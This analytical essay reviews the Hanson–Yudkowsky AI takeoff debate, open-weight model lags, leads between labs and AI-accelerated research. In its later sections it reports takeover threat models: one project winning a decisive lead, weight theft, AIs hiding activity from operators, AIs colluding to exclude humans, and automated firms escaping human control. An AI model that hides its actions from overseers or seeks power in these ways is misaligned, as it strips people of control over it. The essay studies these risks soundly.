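A detailed 2023 scoring of the debate's predictions put Hanson slightly ahead. Yudkowsky earned the point about Cyc, and a smaller one because AI was plainly arriving before brain emulations, which Hanson had thought somewhat more likely to come first. Hanson earned points for predicting that content would pass easily between systems and that improvements in method would spread. The scoring left open who had been right about the value of human content, and whether progress had come from a few large insights or many small ones.

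The evidence on computing power also favours Hanson, and it bears on whether a takeoff would be local. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. But the boom in neural networks began in 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than before, and the computing used for the biggest training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020. A project that needs a huge data centre is hard to hide in a basement, and it cannot grow overnight without more chips.

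Some readers of the scoring would have reversed the verdict on sharing. They pointed out that models can be merged only if they share a starting model, that there is no good way to transfer knowledge between unrelated language models, and that people retrain systems far more often than they reuse them. Others thought Hanson got too much credit overall, because someone who admired Cyc and expected each skill to need its own engineering should have been astonished by a general language model. Another objection, about computing power, was that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from a few of today's papers than from today's chips.

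Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about sharing partly because they use the word "content" differently. Yudkowsky was describing two finished AIs trying to trade what they have learned, which is still rare. Hanson was describing developers building on each other's work, which they do constantly through published methods, downloaded models and copied outputs. Hanson's kind of sharing matters more to whether one project will leave the rest behind, because it lets a rival catch up even if the AIs can't exchange what they have learned.

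### How far behind are the followers?

The most obvious test of whether projects that share their work do better than those that don't is to compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose makers don't release the parameters. The closed models are ahead. Researchers measure the gap by taking the best open-weight model on a given date and finding how much earlier the best closed model was at the same level.

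The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines scores from many tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the index limited to cybersecurity. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different general index, and Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. Their estimates differ by a factor of about two:

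| Measured by | What the estimate covers | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

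Some of the difference comes from the counting rules. Epoch's scores are uncertain, so it treats an open-weight model as having caught up unless a statistical test shows that the closed model is better. If it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, its estimated lag would rise from four months to six. The lag also depends on the date of measurement. The open-weight leader in Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because nobody had released a better open-weight model in those 29 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

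Trend lines through such figures are unreliable. In June 2026 Dborin, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended a line through one popular index and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of three months. Dborin also found that the average lag over 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months.

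The lag is probably longer than most of these figures suggest. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or by accident, and makers of open-weight models seem to do this more. Around the middle of 2026, across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. The gap had been smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and had grown since. The larger figure may be somewhat too high, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse. *What comes next with open models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, puts the usual lag at 6 to 18 months.

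Followers seem to need much less computing than leaders. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 less than six months after it, using about a tenth of the training compute, though the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Hanson would expect this where ideas leak between projects.

The closed companies' lead does not refute "Shared AI Wins". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the common design, hire from each other and read everyone's published research, while keeping their best models to themselves. They are much more like the firm in the worked example that takes without giving than like a project that started from scratch. Such a firm can stay ahead for as long as its own secrets leak slowly.

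### The gap between the leaders

The open-weight lag is also weak evidence of whether one company is pulling away from its closest rivals, because those rivals' models are closed too. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's general index with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

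Epoch found that eight points corresponded to about four months in early 2026. By that rough conversion, Google was about six weeks behind in October, and Anthropic's new model was two or three months ahead of the October leaders. The lead has also changed hands, and so far being ahead in one round has not let any company pull far ahead in the next. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score in February, by a margin well within the error, and OpenAI was in front by April.

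The public figures cover only models that companies have released, and they rule out a large lead among them. Epoch notes that leading laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for reasons of safety, business or competition, so a company could be further ahead than any public index shows. A model that speeds up its maker's own research would matter most while it was still private.

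The leaders' advantage could also start to grow. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies training on user feedback as the first clear technical area in which closed laboratories could dominate. A company with many customers sees where its model fails and can use this information to improve the model, which brings in more customers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately sends nothing back to its maker. Hanson listed this cumulative advantage in 2008 among the things that widen a lead, and the company has no need to share the resulting content.

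## Could a short lead become decisive, and would people be safe if it did not?

A lead of two or three months has not yet let any AI company dominate its rivals. Whether it ever could depends on how fast AI improves and how much of the improvement stays inside one company. Hanson still expects fast but shared growth. According to *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply to a 2023 essay by Hanson, he expects the world economy to go through a transition lasting about a decade, sometime in the next few centuries. He thinks the economy may then double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now.

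So a person can expect very fast growth and still doubt that any project will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. They can also expect slower growth and think that one project might still gain such an advantage.

### Why Hanson still doubts a local takeoff

Hanson's later case rests mostly on lumpiness, meaning how much AI progress comes in a few large advances rather than many small ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argues that if human-level AI arrived all at once, and people expected it in two centuries on average, there would be a one-in-two-hundred chance of its arriving next year, so somebody should prepare now. If it requires a great many small advances, he says, people will see it coming.

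Hanson offers two kinds of evidence that advances are small. The first is that the most cited academic papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and the pattern is much the same in every field. The second is his example of the locomotive. The biggest jumps in the performance of the best engine make up a small part of the total improvement since about 1800. He accepts that AlphaGo was a large single advance, but thinks it was no larger than others in seventy years of computing. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reaches a similar view. It measures a jump by the number of years of earlier progress it equals. Large jumps are rare in other technologies, and it finds no convincing argument that they are more likely in AI.

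The citation evidence is weak because citations measure how researchers give credit, not how much a method improves a machine. Hanson also said in the interview that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that the current boom looked like earlier ones. Both judgements look worse now. But AI could arrive in small steps even if it comes much sooner than he expected, so his bad guess about timing doesn't show that he was wrong about lumpiness.

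In his 2023 essay, Hanson put the chance of a disastrous foom at "much less than one percent". He argued that it requires an advance that is very lumpy, improves abilities across the board, and is kept secret by one project for a long time, and that each of these features is rare. The AI must also become an agent with its own goals, and those goals must change radically without its owners noticing.

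The chances of these three conditions can be multiplied together only if the conditions are independent. If each holds 10% of the time, all three will hold 0.1% of the time if they are independent, but up to 10% of the time if they share a cause. An AI finding a much better way to improve itself might be such a cause, since that advance would be both large and broad. Secrecy is less closely tied to size and breadth, so leaks matter a lot to Hanson's case.

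Hanson applied the same thinking to how AI systems would be organised in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed that advanced AI would consist of many specialised services, often from separate firms, with no single agent in charge. Hanson liked the proposal and compared its critics to Marx and Engels, who expected each industry to end up under one monopolist. Economists have found that firms mostly buy from other firms unless a task needs close coordination with their own decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Hanson added that people who fear very large AI firms could start by addressing rules that already favour large firms, such as regulations with fixed compliance costs.

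One of the critics he quotes, the AI researcher Rohin Shah, thought that a single system trained to do a whole job would usually beat one assembled from parts. The critics have been more accurate on this point. One model can now translate, recognise images and write code, whereas Drexler had listed translation and image recognition as separate services. Yet several firms sell such models, so making a system that does nearly every task has not given any one firm the whole market.

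### What a "slow" takeoff would look like

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has since taken up Hanson's side of the argument. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano set out his view that takeoff will be slow, meaning that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

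Doubling in four years is slow only by comparison, since it means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown for long. Christiano argues that AI will already have transformed the world before anyone builds an incredibly powerful version. It is usually easier to build a worse version of something first, and a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would be nearly as useful. He thinks most technologies have followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

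The chimpanzee, Yudkowsky's counterexample at Jane Street, seems to be another exception. Christiano answers that evolution didn't select chimps for usefulness, whereas developers try to make AI useful at every stage, so he expects AI's usefulness to rise more smoothly.

Going through the essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky agreed that every powerful system has precursors, but denied that a machine with 95% of the right parts must have even a tenth of the effect. He pointed out that chimpanzees, close relatives of humans, never got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Some abilities are also of little use until they are complete. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators still has good reason to behave, but loses that reason once it can hide everything.

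He also objected to using world output as the measure. If an AI designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, people get it barely any sooner, because approval takes most of the time. He therefore expected output to grow at an ordinary rate until an AI killed everyone.

Yudkowsky's point about output is good, and it makes the dispute hard to settle in advance. World output has not yet doubled in anything like four years. Christiano can say the takeoff hasn't started, while Yudkowsky can say he expected this. Christiano's definition is also only about speed. An economy could meet it whether a hundred AI projects shared the growth or one project did most of the important research.

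### How one project could win a slow takeoff

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, considered that last possibility in 2019. He assumed, as Christiano had suggested, that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run ten to a hundred times faster. Even on that assumption, he put the chance that some AI project or AI could take over the world at 30% or more.

Kokotajlo's argument starts from military history. New kinds of warship made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were soon made obsolete themselves. He thought that several times in the past three hundred years, the strongest country could have beaten the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. No country took over because none had a thirty-year lead. But if progress ran ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of four months to three years would give the same advantage, and leads of that size are common.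 The Soviet Union, for example, took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project.

Christiano doubted that a company could hoard its discoveries for long. It would need chips, energy and other firms' inventions, and rivals that sold their own inventions could buy more of these. He found it easier to believe that a major country might pull ahead. His argument about companies is weaker for today's AI companies, because they can sell access to their models while keeping the models themselves.

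Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake himself and later withdrew the central argument. He had not distinguished a lead measured in ideas from a lead measured in time. If two identical cars speed up on a slip road, one three seconds ahead of the other, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes instead from a strong wind behind both cars, the distance hardly grows and the lead in seconds shrinks. Public research acts like that wind. If the leading project gets 90% of its new ideas from it, the project's lead in time shrinks as the whole field progresses.

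### What three months could be worth

The effect of a short lead depends heavily on where the acceleration comes from. In an invented example, two projects each make one month's worth of progress per month, and the follower is three months behind. Once a project passes a certain threshold, its own AI does its research and the project moves ten times faster.

The leader crosses the threshold first and begins to progress ten times faster. The follower crosses it three months later, by which time the leader has made as much progress as would have taken thirty months at the old rate. Both then move at the faster speed, so the follower is still three months behind, but the gap in ability is ten times what it was.

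If a fifth of the leader's new progress leaks in a form the follower can use at once, the follower gains one month's worth of progress from its own work and two months' worth from the leak each month, so it reaches the threshold after one month instead of three. If the acceleration instead comes from public tools that both projects get on the same day, the gap in ability doesn't grow.

| Source of the tenfold speed | Gap in ability, in months of old-rate progress | Lag by the calendar |
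|---|---|---|
| The leader's private AI, no leaks | 30 | 3 months |
| The leader's private AI, one fifth leaks | 10 | 1 month |
| Public tools, available to both at once | 3 | 9 days |

The first two rows show where the projects stand when the follower reaches the threshold. Neither project makes a sudden discovery in any row. One starts to speed up earlier than the other, so Hanson's evidence that discoveries tend to be small doesn't rule out the top row. His evidence about leaks is more relevant.

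If research ran ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth thirty months of progress, which may not be decisive either. Kokotajlo's yardstick for a decisive lead is thirty years, and a three-month lead would be worth that much only if research ran 120 times faster. But his yardstick comes from ships and aircraft, and AI's abilities have recently changed far more in thirty months than a navy usually did.

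A model is a file, so a thief who copied the leader's model a month after it crossed the threshold would close the whole gap in ability. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies assume the Chinese government has probably penetrated those companies already.

But the thief would still need chips to run it, and chips can't be copied the way ideas can. If research speed were proportional to computing power and the leader moved at ten times the old rate, a thief with half the leader's chips would move at five times the old rate. Each month it would fall behind by another five months of progress at the old rate, however good its spies were.

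A follower with more chips could overtake the leader once it had the leader's methods. The need for huge data centres would also give rivals and governments some warning, though it wouldn't make a takeover by a very rich company or a large state less likely.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The example assumes that AI can make its developer's research ten times faster, but so far there is little sign of anything close to that. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Google's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and more investment in the organisation.

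In late November, by contrast, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google had released four of the models in five weeks, starting with Argon. AI now helps DeepMind's researchers design models, generate training data and find faults, though Kavukcuoglu did not say that the process runs by itself.

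Both accounts could be true if AI helped mainly with the later models, or helped Google release models sooner without making each one much better. The report is better evidence of the size of the effect, because Google had measured something, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave no figure and had products to promote. But the report is older and describes only one company.

Mantell and Stewart report that AI models also could not yet take over from people at the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles.

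Predictions of what would happen once AI could do all of AI research come from models, and their results depend heavily on guesses. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, estimated how much AI could progress through better software alone if the supply of chips stayed fixed. Their estimate depended on how much faster research ran at the start, how quickly further improvements became harder to find, and how far software was from its limits. They thought there was about a 60% chance that more than three years' progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' progress would.

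On those estimates, the tenfold speed in the example is possible but high. At three times the old speed, a three-month lead would grow to nine months' worth of progress instead of thirty. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence across every domain. If he is right, a project could get far ahead at building AI and still lack some abilities it would need to dominate the world.

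### Many AIs, and the people among them

If leaks, trade and rival data centres keep any one project from dominating, the outcome is multipolar, meaning that several AI projects or systems hold power. Yudkowsky argued in 2008, as a fallback, that this would not save anybody, because people couldn't use the skills and improvements that AIs sold each other. A human brain has no documentation, nobody designed it for upgrades, and its neurons fire at most a hundred or so times a second. Humanity would be like a country that cannot adopt new technology or receive investment.

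Economists usually answer that even an unproductive worker can gain from trade, because everyone has something they are relatively good at. Yudkowsky replied that trade takes effort, since somebody must train the worker and check the results. He argued that a very fast AI would not spend what felt to it like a year explaining an idea to a person who would probably get it wrong.

He also said in the comments on "Wrapping Up" that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't leave each other behind than that they won't leave people behind. He reasoned that AIs with no built-in regard for people would all gain by cutting "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans" out of the system, and would easily agree to do so.

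Hanson thought it would be far from easy for AIs to rob humans. He argued that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that these would also protect people. An AI that helped to rob humans would have to wonder whether it might be robbed next. He also asked why AIs not specially designed to be friendly would be completely selfish. In the post itself, he suggested treating AIs somewhat like pit bulls, which he thought people should be allowed to raise only if they can pay for any harm the dogs do. Developers and their insurers would then have a reason to test for dangers and to slow down.

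History only partly supports Hanson's argument. Rich countries do protect retirees' savings, partly because the same rules protect everyone else's. But European powers kept up treaties and markets among themselves while they divided up Africa. They could tell insiders from outsiders, and robbing outsiders did not make European investors' property unsafe. AIs could tell people from AIs just as easily. Hanson's argument works best if human and AI property are so entangled that nobody can seize one without threatening the other.

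In 2021 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described how people might lose out without any AI deciding to rob them. In his story, companies adopt software that manages staff better than managers do. Companies that don't adopt it can't compete, and before long AI runs entire firms. The automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, until together they can make everything they need. By the time people notice that the firms are pursuing production at humanity's expense, they depend on the firms and cannot stop them. The firms gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch argues that one firm's refusal to take part would not prevent this, because competition would lead another firm to take its place.

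Christiano replied that the story still depends on AIs that fail to do what their owners want. Shareholders do not want to suffocate, and an AI that served them would warn them and help them reach an agreement with their rivals. This reply is strong if people own the firms and their AIs are loyal, but it is weaker if the warning comes when stopping would ruin whoever stopped first, because loyal AIs alone don't make rivals trust each other.

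Hanson had a different reason to doubt that clever AIs would escape their owners' control. In the AI Impacts interview, he said that economists have long studied how to get agents to serve the interests of the people they act for, and have not found the problem to be worse when the agent is smarter. However, the agents in those studies were humans whose work other humans could check, so the findings are little evidence about agents whose work no person can judge.

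Time would help, because people could find out which institutions work while AIs were still weak enough to correct. *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* favours a slow takeoff for roughly this reason, but with reservations, because AI would already have caused huge economic and social changes before it became superhuman.

A multipolar world might also contain fewer independent parties than it seems to. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three best AIs, about ten minds would "get to decide almost everything", and whoever controlled them would not need people. Hanson argues that institutions would protect humans because a great many AIs would find it hard to agree on whom to exclude, but ten would find it much easier.
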